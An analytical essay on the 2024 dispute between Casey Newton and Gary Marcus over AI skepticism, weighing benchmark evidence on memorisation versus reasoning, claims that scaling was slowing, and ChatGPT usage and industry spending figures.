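# Casey Newton's "The phony comforts of AI skepticism" and Gary Marcus's rebuttal

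## What Newton and Marcus wrote, and whether Newton described the skeptics fairly

In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in their newsletters about how seriously critics should take the AI systems behind chatbots. Newton accused many skeptics of taking comfort in the flaws of current systems and so missing how capable and dangerous those systems were becoming. Marcus, the only skeptic Newton named, replied that Newton had attributed to him a view he did not hold and then used it to dismiss a whole field.

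Newton writes the newsletter Platformer, and in 2024 he also co-hosted the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* with Kevin Roose. The two have since moved to NPR with an AI podcast called *Machine Gods* (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. He became a public figure in the AI debate in 2023, when he sat beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a Senate hearing where both men urged politicians to consider regulation (The Star, *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, 2025).

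Newton and Marcus wrote about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, and especially about large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Companies had improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger models. By late 2024 some people inside and outside the industry thought scaling had reached diminishing returns, with each increase bringing a smaller improvement than the last. Two other terms recur: artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, one that far exceeds the best of them.

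### Two rounds in a week

In late November 2024, Newton attended the first meeting of the Curve, a conference in Berkeley for engineers from the big technology companies, independent safety researchers, academics and people who had worked in government. He was struck by the distance between "external" critics of AI, who write about it on social networks and in newsletters, and "internal" critics, who build or study the systems. This led him to write *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer on 5 December, in which he divided the critics into two camps. In his view, the external critics hold that AI is "fake and sucks", while the internal critics believe that it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the internal critics.

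Newton had emailed Marcus that same afternoon. Marcus sent back notes and, by his own account, saw the finished essay online two hours later. He replied the next morning with *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. Mind Matters' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”* (2024) confirms the date. Marcus's reply began with a list of things Newton had got right, followed by a much longer list of things he had got wrong.

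Other writers joined in over the weekend, and Newton answered them together in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, wrote in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that Newton had posted it "last night". Karpf's archive dates his own piece 10 December, so Newton's appeared on the 9th.

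Newton's follow-up is behind Platformer's paywall, and the public knows its argument only through people who disliked it. Karpf says Newton still thought his two camps were a fair description. According to Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Newton pointed to his own reporting on deepfakes to show that he knew AI's drawbacks, and he did not suggest ignoring present harms. Marcus's rebuttal adds that Newton accused his critics of intellectual dishonesty and found few of them interested in whether scaling would lead to superintelligence. Newton's reasons may well have been better than these hostile summaries suggest.

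Marcus wrote the last piece, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, around 11 December. In it he mentions that the robotaxi company Cruise had shut down "just yesterday", and General Motors announced that closure on 10 December. He mainly argued that speaking of diminishing returns meant that LLMs were improving less than they had between 2020 and 2022, not that they had stopped improving. No skeptic he knew of denied that progress in those years had been quick. He answered the charge of incuriosity by saying that whether scaling could lead to superintelligence had been perhaps the central question of his newsletter since its first post. He ended by challenging Newton to have him and two other critics on *Hard Fork*.

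### The argument Newton ascribed to the skeptics

Newton described the "fake and sucks" position as a series of claims, each depending on the ones before it, and then wrote that he had come to associate the view with Marcus. The table below lists each claim with Marcus's position on it. Marcus's words are from his first reply, except those on investment, which are from his second.

| The claim, as Newton put it | Marcus's position | In his words |
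|---|---|---|
| LLMs cannot produce superintelligence, because they only predict and do not understand concepts as people do | Accepts, for LLMs improved by scaling alone | "we will need new ideas" |
| Scaling has begun to show diminishing returns | Accepts, as a strong bet | "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it" |
| These limits are permanent, and companies may never get around them | Qualifies: other methods can get around them | "it won't slow down forever" |
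| Silicon Valley will probably never recoup its investment, because most people will never find the products worth paying for | Accepts the forecast, mostly for other reasons | "unlikely to pay off" |
| Superintelligence is unlikely any time soon, if ever | Accepts "soon", rejects "if ever" | "AGI will come, just not soon" |
| LLMs will soon go the way of NFTs and DAOs | Rejects | LLMs are "one tool among many" |

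Marcus agrees with only part of the claim about permanence. He thinks the flaws are inherent in LLMs. He says he warned in 1998 that neural networks would struggle with abstract reasoning and unusual cases, and that the finding has held ever since. But he disagrees that AI companies are stuck with these flaws, since he has never thought the field must stay with this approach. For decades he has recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or symbol-handling programs, and he expects an LLM to be one component of whatever eventually works.

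The financial forecast Newton ascribed to the skeptics is close to Marcus's own, but the reasoning is different. In Newton's version, the investment fails because the products are never good enough. Marcus worried mainly that no company has a "moat", an advantage that rivals cannot copy, so competition drives prices down while costs keep rising. An industry can lose money this way even if customers like its products. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) again argued mainly from competition, falling prices and the cost of training, though he also cited unreliability and doubted that improvement would come fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

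The final step is the conclusion that LLMs will fade as NFTs and DAOs did. An NFT is a token that records ownership of a digital item on a blockchain, and a DAO is an organization whose members govern it through blockchain votes. Newton used them as examples of a fad that had passed. If the first two claims in the table are true, no LLM will ever become superintelligent, and each round of scaling will bring less improvement than the last. But those limits on future progress don't determine how useful LLMs already are, and people rarely give up a tool because it has stopped improving. Marcus says he uses speech recognition and GPS navigation almost every day, though neither will become superintelligent.

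Adding the claims about permanence and money does not close the gap. If investors never recover what they spent on training, shareholders lose money and some companies fail, but the trained models still exist, and someone can keep running them as long as users will pay the running costs. Most NFT buyers, by contrast, hoped to resell their NFTs, so a fall in price removed their main reason for owning one. Jon Bateman raised the same issue when he interviewed the writer Ed Zitron for the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's biggest skeptic sees a bubble*. He separated critics such as Marcus, who say that LLMs are a technical dead end, from critics such as Zitron, who say that the economics do not work, and asked whether someone who believes in a bubble must also believe that the technology is bad. I think it is clear from the chain above that they need not.

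Newton himself called this final conclusion "rarely stated". In other words he inferred it, and then put Marcus's name to the inference.

### Did Marcus invite the description?

Newton described Marcus fairly, up to a point. He quoted Marcus telling people that AI was "wildly overhyped" and "will soon flame out", and a year before that predicting a "fairly swift end" for the generative AI field. The older remark was qualified with "at least at current valuations", which limits it to what the companies are worth. "Flame out" has no such limit in Newton's quotation, so readers would naturally take it to mean that the technology was about to fade. Marcus says he never claimed LLMs would disappear altogether. That may be so, but in August 2023 he published an article titled *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*. He later explained that he meant a financial dud, but the title doesn't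 include that qualification.

Newton's definition of "real" also helps him. Early in the essay, he defined a real technology as a genuine innovation that will probably sustain a large and profitable industry. Someone who doubts the business model of LLMs therefore doubts that generative AI is real in Newton's sense, however often they use a chatbot. Marcus's retort, "Of course AI is real", used both "AI" and "real" more loosely. His own examples were speech recognition, navigation, web search and recommendation engines, though he added that students and programmers use LLMs a great deal. The two men were partly arguing about different things. Newton's wording is still a problem, because hardly anyone who reads the word "fake" will think of an innovative product with poor margins.

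Newton also conceded a good deal in the essay itself. He wrote that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but that his arguments were "extremely useful" to people who do, because they lent the position academic credentials. Later in the essay, Newton correctly reported that Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive but doubts that generative AI will deliver it. This contradicts the "if ever" he had attributed to Marcus a few paragraphs earlier. Only a patient reader of the whole essay would come away with roughly the right idea of Marcus's position.

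The concession only made Marcus angrier. He objected that because unnamed people might find his real views convenient, Newton was holding him responsible for a view he did not hold. He compared this to admitting that Taylor Swift does not endorse murder and then adding that some murderers probably enjoy her music. Marcus could not recall ever saying that LLMs "suck"; the AI researcher Yann LeCun had said so, and Altman later said it of GPT-4. Marcus believed that scaling LLMs would probably not lead to AGI, that the business looked doubtful, and that the tools were nonetheless powerful, unreliable and for that reason already dangerous. This combination of views fits neither of Newton's two camps.

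Marcus is right on the narrow question of attribution. Newton could still defend the weaker claim that Marcus's work encourages complacency in others, whatever Marcus intends, but Newton's essay does not identify anyone affected this way. The journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024) pointed out in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* that Newton had misrepresented the only critic he named.

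The audience did exist, though. Karpf, who counts himself a skeptic, admitted that anyone who searched his social media posts could surely find him saying some version of "AI is fake and it sucks", probably while laughing at a headline. He complained that Newton had judged a whole group by its most flippant remarks when the same people had written serious critiques. But he conceded that, from a certain vantage point, skeptics had spent years saying that AI could not do images, then that it could not do video, without admitting how fast it was improving. A few months later the newsletter writer Max Read looked back at the essay and at similar columns by Nate Silver and Ezra Klein. He found their targets vague, and thought they were reacting less to the rigorous critics than to a dismissive mood on social media, which he had noticed himself and often found annoying. The fairest reading of Newton's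 essay, it seems to me, is that he described this mood accurately enough but chose the wrong man to represent it.

Newton and Marcus agreed on most of what ought to be done. Both said that nobody can guarantee an AI system will be honest, harmless or helpful, and Newton quoted Marcus approvingly on this. Both wanted a dedicated AI regulator in the United States, and neither wanted it to be David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Donald Trump had just picked to lead on AI policy. Newton asked skeptics to plan for a world in which scaling keeps working. Marcus thought it would not, but he wrote that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing immediately. He called for a global treaty, which he expected to take about a decade to negotiate. He also accepted that AI skepticism is a fair subject for criticism.

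### Riley's map of the skeptics

Within the week, Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, tried to identify who might represent the skeptics better than Marcus. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, sorted the skeptics he knew of into eight groups, gave Marcus a category of his own, and asked whether each group's members believe that AI is fake or that it sucks.

Riley answered no for seven of the eight groups. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI but are often hopeful about other methods. Some linguists and neuroscientists use LLMs in their own research. Writers and artists worry about what generative AI does to culture, and teachers worry that students will use it to avoid thinking, a fear that makes little sense if the technology does not work. Riley named another group after DAIR, the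 research institute Timnit Gebru founded, whose members regard AI as a real and dangerous concentration of power. The "Princeton School" of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likes AI and rejects predictions of doom. The seventh group explains how the models work and where they fail. Riley put the programmer Simon Willison there, and Willison (2024) said the description sounded right to him.

The exception was what Riley called the neo-Luddite wing: Zitron, the journalist Brian Merchant, and Amy Castor and David Gerard of the website Pivot to AI. For them, his answer was "Kind of". These writers do think that AI sucks and that it may soon be discarded as NFTs were. Riley thought Newton had mistaken this one branch for the whole movement. He had some evidence: when he pressed Newton, on the social network Bluesky, to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and Pivot to AI.

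Riley is not a neutral observer, since he calls himself an AI skeptic and Marcus a friend, and he presented the scheme as his own perception of the field. The scheme also counts schools of thought rather than people. One wing out of eight might have more readers than several of the others combined, which matters because Newton was writing about what the public hears. Newton also didn't invent the position. In a passage that appears in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, the journalist Kelsey Piper later listed the things Zitron doubts, including whether AI has any uses, whether those uses have any economic value, and whether the revenue figures are real. Some skeptics also share the view behind Newton's "if ever". Disconnect's essay dismissed AGI as science fiction and criticized even Marcus for believing in it.

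Still, the division between Marcus and Zitron has held up. In February 2026, *The AI Skeptics*, an episode of the podcast series The Last Invention, covered three camps, which it labeled "AI Is Grift" (with Zitron as the guest), "Wrong Path" (Marcus) and "AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan). "Wrong Path", the view that LLMs cannot reach AGI without new ideas, is very nearly what Marcus had told Newton by email on the afternoon of 5 December 2024.

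### The 2026 wording

Newton returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, this time with Roose. In *Introducing Machine Gods*, which marked the launch of their podcast, Newton and Roose (2026) explained an approach they call "AI realism". They wrote that debate had swung between two poles since the release of ChatGPT. They placed skeptics at one end, citing Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender as examples, who they said "begin with the proposition" that LLMs have critical flaws that will keep them from anything like superintelligence. At the other end were accelerationists, who want the government to help advance and spread the technology as fast as possible.

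This version is much more accurate than the 2024 one. It no longer mentions "fake and sucks" or NFTs, and it keeps only the first claim in Newton's old chain, which Marcus accepts for LLMs on their own. Newton's own position has also changed. In 2024 he belonged to one of his two camps, but now he is among the realists, who stand between the two extremes. He and Roose readily say that AI has yet to deliver the miracles that the heads of the leading labs promised.

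Newton's 2026 description still has some of the earlier problems. By writing "begin with", he treats as a premise something that Marcus presents as a conclusion and says he has argued for in public since 1992. He also pairs Marcus with Bender, though Riley's map had put her in a different group, the DAIR group, whose main concern is who holds power over AI and whom it harms. The motive Newton attributes to skeptics has changed from comforting themselves, in 2024, to self-interest. He now says both poles reflect "the self-interest of those who hold them", and his example of a skeptic is an academic who has spent a career promoting other ways of building AI. That example fits Marcus much better than Bender. Self-interest may even motivate Marcus, but that has no bearing on whether his arguments are sound, and he would reply that his views have mostly brought him ridicule and hate mail.

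The 2026 portrait of the skeptics also leaves out their concern about AI's dangers. Newton and Roose promised to take warnings of catastrophe seriously, but they meant warnings from people leaving the AI labs, much as the "real and dangerous" camp of 2024 had consisted of insiders. Yet six weeks earlier, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) had written that the labs were doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without public consent. He added that he was not much worried about human extinction, but he thought the risks were real and that nobody had a plan for them.

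## Evidence from tests: do corrected errors show general progress?

Newton's best evidence that LLMs were improving came from Marcus's own work. Marcus had spent years publishing questions that OpenAI's GPT models got wrong, and later GPT models got the same questions right. Newton concluded that skeptics were "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while its developers raised the ceiling. Marcus answered that a model can learn the answer to an old question and still have the weakness that the question exposed.

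### The prompts and the hype cycle

Marcus published an early set of tests in January 2020, in a piece for The Gradient titled *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He gave GPT-2 the beginning of a passage and let it continue. When the passage described four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 put the total at 24. It correctly wrote that someone who grew up in Athens spoke Greek, but it gave Creole as the language of someone from Mykonos. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 predicted words without following what was happening in the passage, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

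GPT-3 came out a few months later with more than a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it through a colleague, since OpenAI had not given them access, and described its failures that August in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one prompt, a very thirsty person with a cold, who cannot smell anything, pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. The prompt ends "So you drink it," and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 had produced a sentence that often follows this kind of build-up, without inferring that grape juice is a drink.

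In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that it got between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked, and four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. A year later the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 of the same prompts correctly. This is probably the test Newton meant when he wrote that GPT-4 "got them all right", although Marcus had published more prompts than these.

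Alexander called the pattern a hype cycle, in which a company releases an AI that does amazing things and a critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at some trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, the critic finds slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats. Newton quoted this in Platformer and added that the cycle was still going two years later.

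He left out Alexander's caveat that a programmer could fix the 1960s chatbot ELIZA one complaint at a time, and critics could still rightly say it had nothing like human intelligence. Alexander suspected that Marcus was wrong about GPT, but he did not think the corrected prompts proved it.

### Marcus's two objections

Marcus told Newton by email that the models often correctly answer the exact examples he published but "miss slight variations". In his first public reply, he wrote that the examples were presumably in the training data by now. Researchers call this problem contamination. When test questions or close copies appear in a model's training data, a right answer may reflect memorization rather than skill. Marcus also insisted that fixing an example differs from removing a class of error, and said that none of the weaknesses he and Davis had listed in 2020, including mathematical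 reasoning, had been "remotely robustly solved".

Either objection can be true without the other. A model may still make many mistakes of the same general sort without having memorized any answers, and memorizing 15 answers doesn't rule out that it has also become much better at reasoning.

In 2022, the economist Gary Smith noticed that GPT-3 suddenly gave sensible answers to questions it had recently botched, including two from Marcus and Davis. He concluded that OpenAI's contractors were writing the answers by hand, which would have been worse than contamination. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) spread the accusation, then withdrew it in a postscript after OpenAI denied the practice and Smith accepted that he was mistaken.

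Ordinary contamination is harder to rule out. GPT-4 could have trained on correct answers in the articles about these failures. Marcus and Davis had explained how to get a wide table through a doorway (tip it on its side, or take off the legs), and Alexander had printed the newer model's correct completions. One commenter on the GPT-4 test doubted that contamination would help, but overlooked these answers in saying that the articles contained only GPT-3's bad ones. However, Alexander said he had tried a similar example alongside each prompt and found no sign of cheating, and another commenter reworded a couple of prompts for GPT-4 and saw no decline, though neither published scores.

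In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus passed on Davis's different complaint that Alexander had retested only the prompts the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the new model had started to get wrong. A model that answers each of 100 prompts correctly half the time would fail about 50. Retested on those 50, it would get about 25 right, which would look like progress although the model had not changed. When Davis reran the whole 2020 set, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some that had become worse.

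The complaint weakens Alexander's result considerably but barely affects the GPT-4 result. A model with a 50% chance of passing each prompt would get 15 out of 15 about once in 33,000 attempts. Luck does not explain GPT-4's score, so the explanation is either memory or skill.

### How to tell memory from skill

A tester can separate the two by writing new versions of the published questions that require the same reasoning but change the names, numbers or settings, then scoring the old and new models on both sets. All the numbers in this table are invented.

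| Invented model | Published questions right | Fresh variants right |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| New model that memorized the answers | 95 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| New model that became better at reasoning | 95 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| New model that did some of each | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Newton's evidence covers only the middle column, where the three new models look identical. The gap between the columns measures memory, while the rise in the right-hand column from the old model's 40 measures general progress. The model in the bottom row has both a large gap and a large rise, so Marcus could truthfully say that it drops 20 points on unfamiliar questions, and Newton that it gets 35 more of them right than the old model did.

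With 100 questions in each set, a two-point difference could easily be luck. A gap can also have causes other than memorization. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers in a problem also changes its mathematical constraints, so a variant may be harder.

### What variant tests have found

In his second reply, Marcus defended his old warnings about abstract reasoning and cited a "recent Apple study" without naming it. He almost certainly meant *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which had appeared two months earlier. The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, turned each into a template, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

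For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the scores on the variants, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into training data. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized how much scores varied between batches of 100 variants, by more than 12 points for one model. This variation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly would have best and worst scores about 18 points apart over 50 such batches by luck alone.

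Their other experiment supported Marcus more. They added clauses to word problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65 percent, and even o1-preview, one of OpenAI's new reasoning models, declined significantly. Current models were still making a general class of error of the kind Marcus had described.

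By 2026 the effect of changing names and numbers was small even for inexpensive models. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand pairs of original and altered problems. The model scored 97.9 percent on the originals and 96.6 percent on the altered versions. Kutakh counted changes in both directions, as Davis had wanted: 18 problems went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. However, the altered problems had been public since Apple released them in 2024. Developers also commonly train models on varied problems to make them more robust, according to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026). Marcus's distinction becomes less clear here, because training on enough variants of a problem is one way to remove a class of error.

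In a harder test from Oracle in May 2026, *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues) rewrote the stories themselves, so that a spreading plague might become a spreading rumor, but kept the calculation and the answer. It tested 14 model configurations, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. The average score was 2.4 points lower on Apple's variants than on the original questions, and 8.3 points lower when the stories were rewritten as well. For GPT-5, set to a medium level of reasoning, the drops were 1.3 and 7.6 points.

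Some of the larger drop probably reflects how the team chose its questions. They tested candidate questions on three older models and discarded many that all three handled alike, which left a harder set. Some of the wording is also doubtful. In one example, a shopper "spent $1100" and had 1 percent of her money left as change. The calculation the team meant to preserve uses $1,100 as the amount she brought to the market, so a model that took "spent" literally would be marked wrong.

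Still, Singh and colleagues found direct signs that models had memorized answers. A few flawed variants had accidentally changed the calculation, and models sometimes gave the original problem's answer anyway. Other tests also point to memorization. Scores fell by about 5 percent on rewritten questions from a 2022 benchmark but did not fall on rewritten questions from a November 2025 benchmark. Marcus was right that published questions overstate a model's ability. But models that lose 8 points on a deliberately difficult rewrite have clearly learned much more than the published answers, and Newton's conclusion is sounder than the test he based it on.

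### Was scaling slowing down?

Newton and Marcus also disagreed about what past progress implied for the future. Alexander had made the optimistic case in a second 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and answered more questions, and he guessed, irresponsibly by his own account, that the human brain was a thousand times larger than GPT-3. He asked why anyone should expect the improvement to stop just short of human level. Marcus replied to Newton that "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't". Neither argument shows when growth will stop, so the dispute depended on whether it had already begun to slow.

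In his second reply, Marcus cited test scores and statements from people with inside knowledge. Google's Gemini 2 had just scored 35.1 on LiveBench, a set of regularly refreshed test questions, against 34.3 for Gemini 1.5. He argued that the small gain couldn't be blamed on the test having become too easy, because both scores left so much room for improvement. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had described diminishing returns, and the heads of Microsoft and Google, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, had said the field would probably need new breakthroughs. Microsoft's chief technology officer had said the opposite in July.

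The executives' remarks are the better evidence, since they ran against their companies' interests. The LiveBench figures compare two products but don't account for how much data or computing power went into either, so they can't measure the return on those inputs.

In his first essay, a few days earlier, Newton had supported his own case with o1 pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released the day the essay appeared. He conceded that it was not "radical, exponential progress", but thought it might be another step toward superintelligence. OpenAI had trained o1 partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out a long series of intermediate steps and training makes the steps that lead to answers a grader marks as right more likely. The trained model also uses more computing power on each question.

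Both men could claim this as support. Marcus had told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because of "other things beyond more data and compute", and reinforcement learning arguably qualified. Karpf agreed with him, noting that GPT-5 was late and that the industry now found o1 more promising. But o1 was still an LLM, without the explicit rules that Marcus favored, and its abilities had still improved. Marcus's wording was also so loose that almost any new training method would confirm it. He deserves credit for saying that simply building larger models would run into trouble, but much less for the slowdown he expected to follow, which he had often speculated might last five years.

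### Whose wrong forecasts deserve leeway?

Marcus defended his record by listing his successes. Besides his forecasts about scaling, he had warned in 2016 that driverless cars would keep meeting situations they could not handle, and in February 2024 that OpenAI's video generator Sora would have trouble with object permanence, the fact that things still exist when out of sight. He admitted one miss, on Winograd schemas, which are questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to. AI solved them faster than he had imagined. That miss is awkward for him because the schemas are a class of problem and not a handful of published examples.

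AI boosters had also made wrong predictions, and Karpf asked which side deserved more leniency. Boosters had said that hallucinations would soon disappear and that GPT-5 would arrive by the summer of 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf thought Newton forgave such people because they were trying to build something. Karpf himself gave a forecast less leeway the more power its backers had. When Altman promises that AI will "solve all of physics", he is raising money that he won't have to return if the prediction fails.

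This is a good rule for deciding whom journalists should question hardest, but it doesn't help predict what AI will be able to do, because self-interest doesn't make a billionaire's forecast less likely to be true. Alexander's practice of giving numerical forecasts is more useful for that, because readers can check them against what happens. In 2022 he gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and only a 40 percent chance that AGI would come without any further major change of approach.

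### Mathematics since the exchange

Marcus listed mathematical reasoning as an unsolved weakness in 2020 and again in December 2024. Kutakh notes that the leading models have since reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for high-school students. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an LLM had solved five of that year's six problems, writing full proofs within the contest's time limit.

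Contamination is unlikely to explain the contest results. The organizers choose new problems every year and keep them secret until the contest, so the problems serve the same purpose as altered versions of old ones. Six problems are too few to measure reliability well, and both models failed the last one. But an inexpensive model scored more than 96 percent on altered school problems, which is some evidence of reliability. Together, the two results show that Marcus's 2024 judgment on mathematics is out of date.

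An earlier result better supports neurosymbolic AI. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combined neural networks with software that follows explicit logical rules. The 2025 models did better while reasoning in ordinary language, though symbolic tools may have helped in other ways, such as during training. On school problems, symbolic tools made little difference. Kutakh also tested a simple hybrid in which Claude wrote programs and a computer did the arithmetic, which doesn't help if the model misreads the question. Accuracy on altered problems fell slightly more than when the model reasoned in words, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

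Mathematics also suits the way companies train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning is easiest where answers can be graded as right or wrong, and a computer can't easily grade whether a researcher has noticed the important result. Success at the Olympiad is therefore weak evidence of progress on the other weaknesses Marcus lists, such as physical and psychological reasoning, which need their own variant tests. But in mathematics, the problems that models fail on have become much harder since GPT-2 wrongly answered that there were 24 cookies on four plates. In the cycle Alexander described, critics moved on to "slightly less trivial tasks" each time, and by July 2025 the problem that neither model solved was the last one in an Olympiad.

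## Evidence from adoption and money: does wide use show that the technology is sound?

Newton defined a real technology as an innovation likely to sustain a large and profitable industry. He argued that generative AI met that standard, citing the number of people using ChatGPT, the amount technology companies planned to spend on it, and ten things AI had done in 2024.

His definition combines claims that can be true without each other. People can find a product useful while the company selling it loses money, and a profitable company can still be worth far less than its shareholders paid. Newton's signs are mostly evidence of usefulness, while Marcus's economic forecasts were mostly about profits and valuations, so both men could be right about a good deal.

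### Users and spending

The week Newton's essay appeared, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. That is good evidence of demand, since people who find a chatbot useless can stop using it. But most of them paid nothing, so the number doesn't show that they would pay enough to cover the service's running costs. It also doesn't measure how much users benefit. Marcus thought most of OpenAI's users might be students writing term papers, and a student who uses ChatGPT to avoid learning counts the same as one who uses it to learn. Popularity also doesn't bring a product closer to AGI.

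The audience has since quadrupled. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users and 50 million individual subscribers. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that the company had passed a billion active users by July. In early December, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, in a briefing that Bloomberg covered and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed. About 11 in 12 users still don't pay, but a fad like NFTs would have faded by now.

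Newton's second sign was the quarter of a trillion dollars that the industry planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. He admitted that investors had misjudged whole sectors before, such as clean technology in the 2000s and, more recently, crypto. But he thought investors were usually right in aggregate, and he took the spending as "a signal that they have already seen something real".

Heavy investment is some evidence that the technology is sound, because executives can see sales figures that outsiders can't. But averaging many investors' judgments only helps if they judge independently. The largest technology companies watch one another closely, and each may build data centers mainly because it fears falling behind the others. If so, four companies' decisions to build are little better evidence of the technology's soundness than one company's.

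Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. These totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. This spending is stronger evidence than Newton had in 2024 that the companies believe in the technology. They also stand to lose more money if they are wrong, since they now need far more revenue to earn back what they spent.

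### Which of the ten uses were generative AI?

Newton considered his list of uses the most persuasive evidence. Marcus objected that it mixed different technologies. He suspected that some of the systems were special-purpose models that either didn't use generative AI or used it as one of several components. Marcus hadn't checked this, but his objection matters because Newton said at the start of his essay that by "AI" he meant generative AI and the LLMs behind it.

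Newton gave each use a single line, so matching a use to a system sometimes requires guessing. These are the most likely matches for five of the ten uses.

| Use on Newton's list | Likeliest system | What kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Halving bank customers' losses from scams | Several measures at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, including payee checks and transaction alerts | Mixed; the contribution of generative AI is unclear |
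| Detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice | Google's HeAR, which turns recordings of coughs and breathing into numbers that a classifier can use | Neither an LLM nor, in use, a generative model |
| Reproducing an ALS patient's lost voice | A brain implant from the University of California, Davis, with software that decodes attempted speech | A specialized decoder, with an LLM and a synthetic voice as components |
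| Piecing together the epic of Gilgamesh | The Fragmentarium at LMU Munich, which searches tablets for overlapping sequences of text | Neither |
| Finding new antibiotics | Several candidates, including SyntheMol, from Stanford and McMaster universities, which designs new molecules | SyntheMol is generative but not an LLM; other candidates only screen existing molecules |

The five examples largely support Marcus's suspicion. None is simply a chatbot put to good use, and the ALS system is close to what he recommends, with an LLM doing one job inside a larger design. HeAR fits slightly less well because, although it is a different kind of product, Google trained it to fill in missing pieces of sound, much as an LLM learns to fill in text.

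Four of the other uses were clearly generative AI: podcasts made from PDFs, poems that readers preferred to human ones, digital avatars that read the news for persecuted Venezuelan journalists, and chatbots with which hundreds of thousands of people had formed intimate relationships. Apart from the avatars, these are the uses people are most likely to consider worthless or harmful. Newton himself suggested that readers may have preferred the AI poems because people prefer bad art. His list shows that machine learning had done impressive things in 2024, but the most impressive of them, the medical and scholarly successes, provide little evidence about LLMs.

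### Why people and firms buy it

Ongweso similarly complained that Newton counted anything "compute heavy" as AI in order to defend generative AI. His larger objection was that Newton never asked why people were using the products. In a passage Marcus quoted, Ongweso argued that Newton's framework could not explain which workplaces were adopting generative AI and why, or what the quarter-trillion dollars was buying. He thought Newton preferred stories about consumer behavior to a close look at OpenAI's finances.

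What a usage figure means depends on why people adopted the technology. One company may buy chatbot licenses because its staff work faster with them, and another because its managers are afraid of looking old-fashioned. Both add to the number of users. A third may buy them to replace some of its staff, and its shareholders may then gain what the workers lose. Ongweso wanted Newton's figures to show more than Newton needed for his narrow point that the technology exists and people want it. But Newton also concluded that AI would transform human life, and to support that he needed to know what adoption was doing for the people involved.

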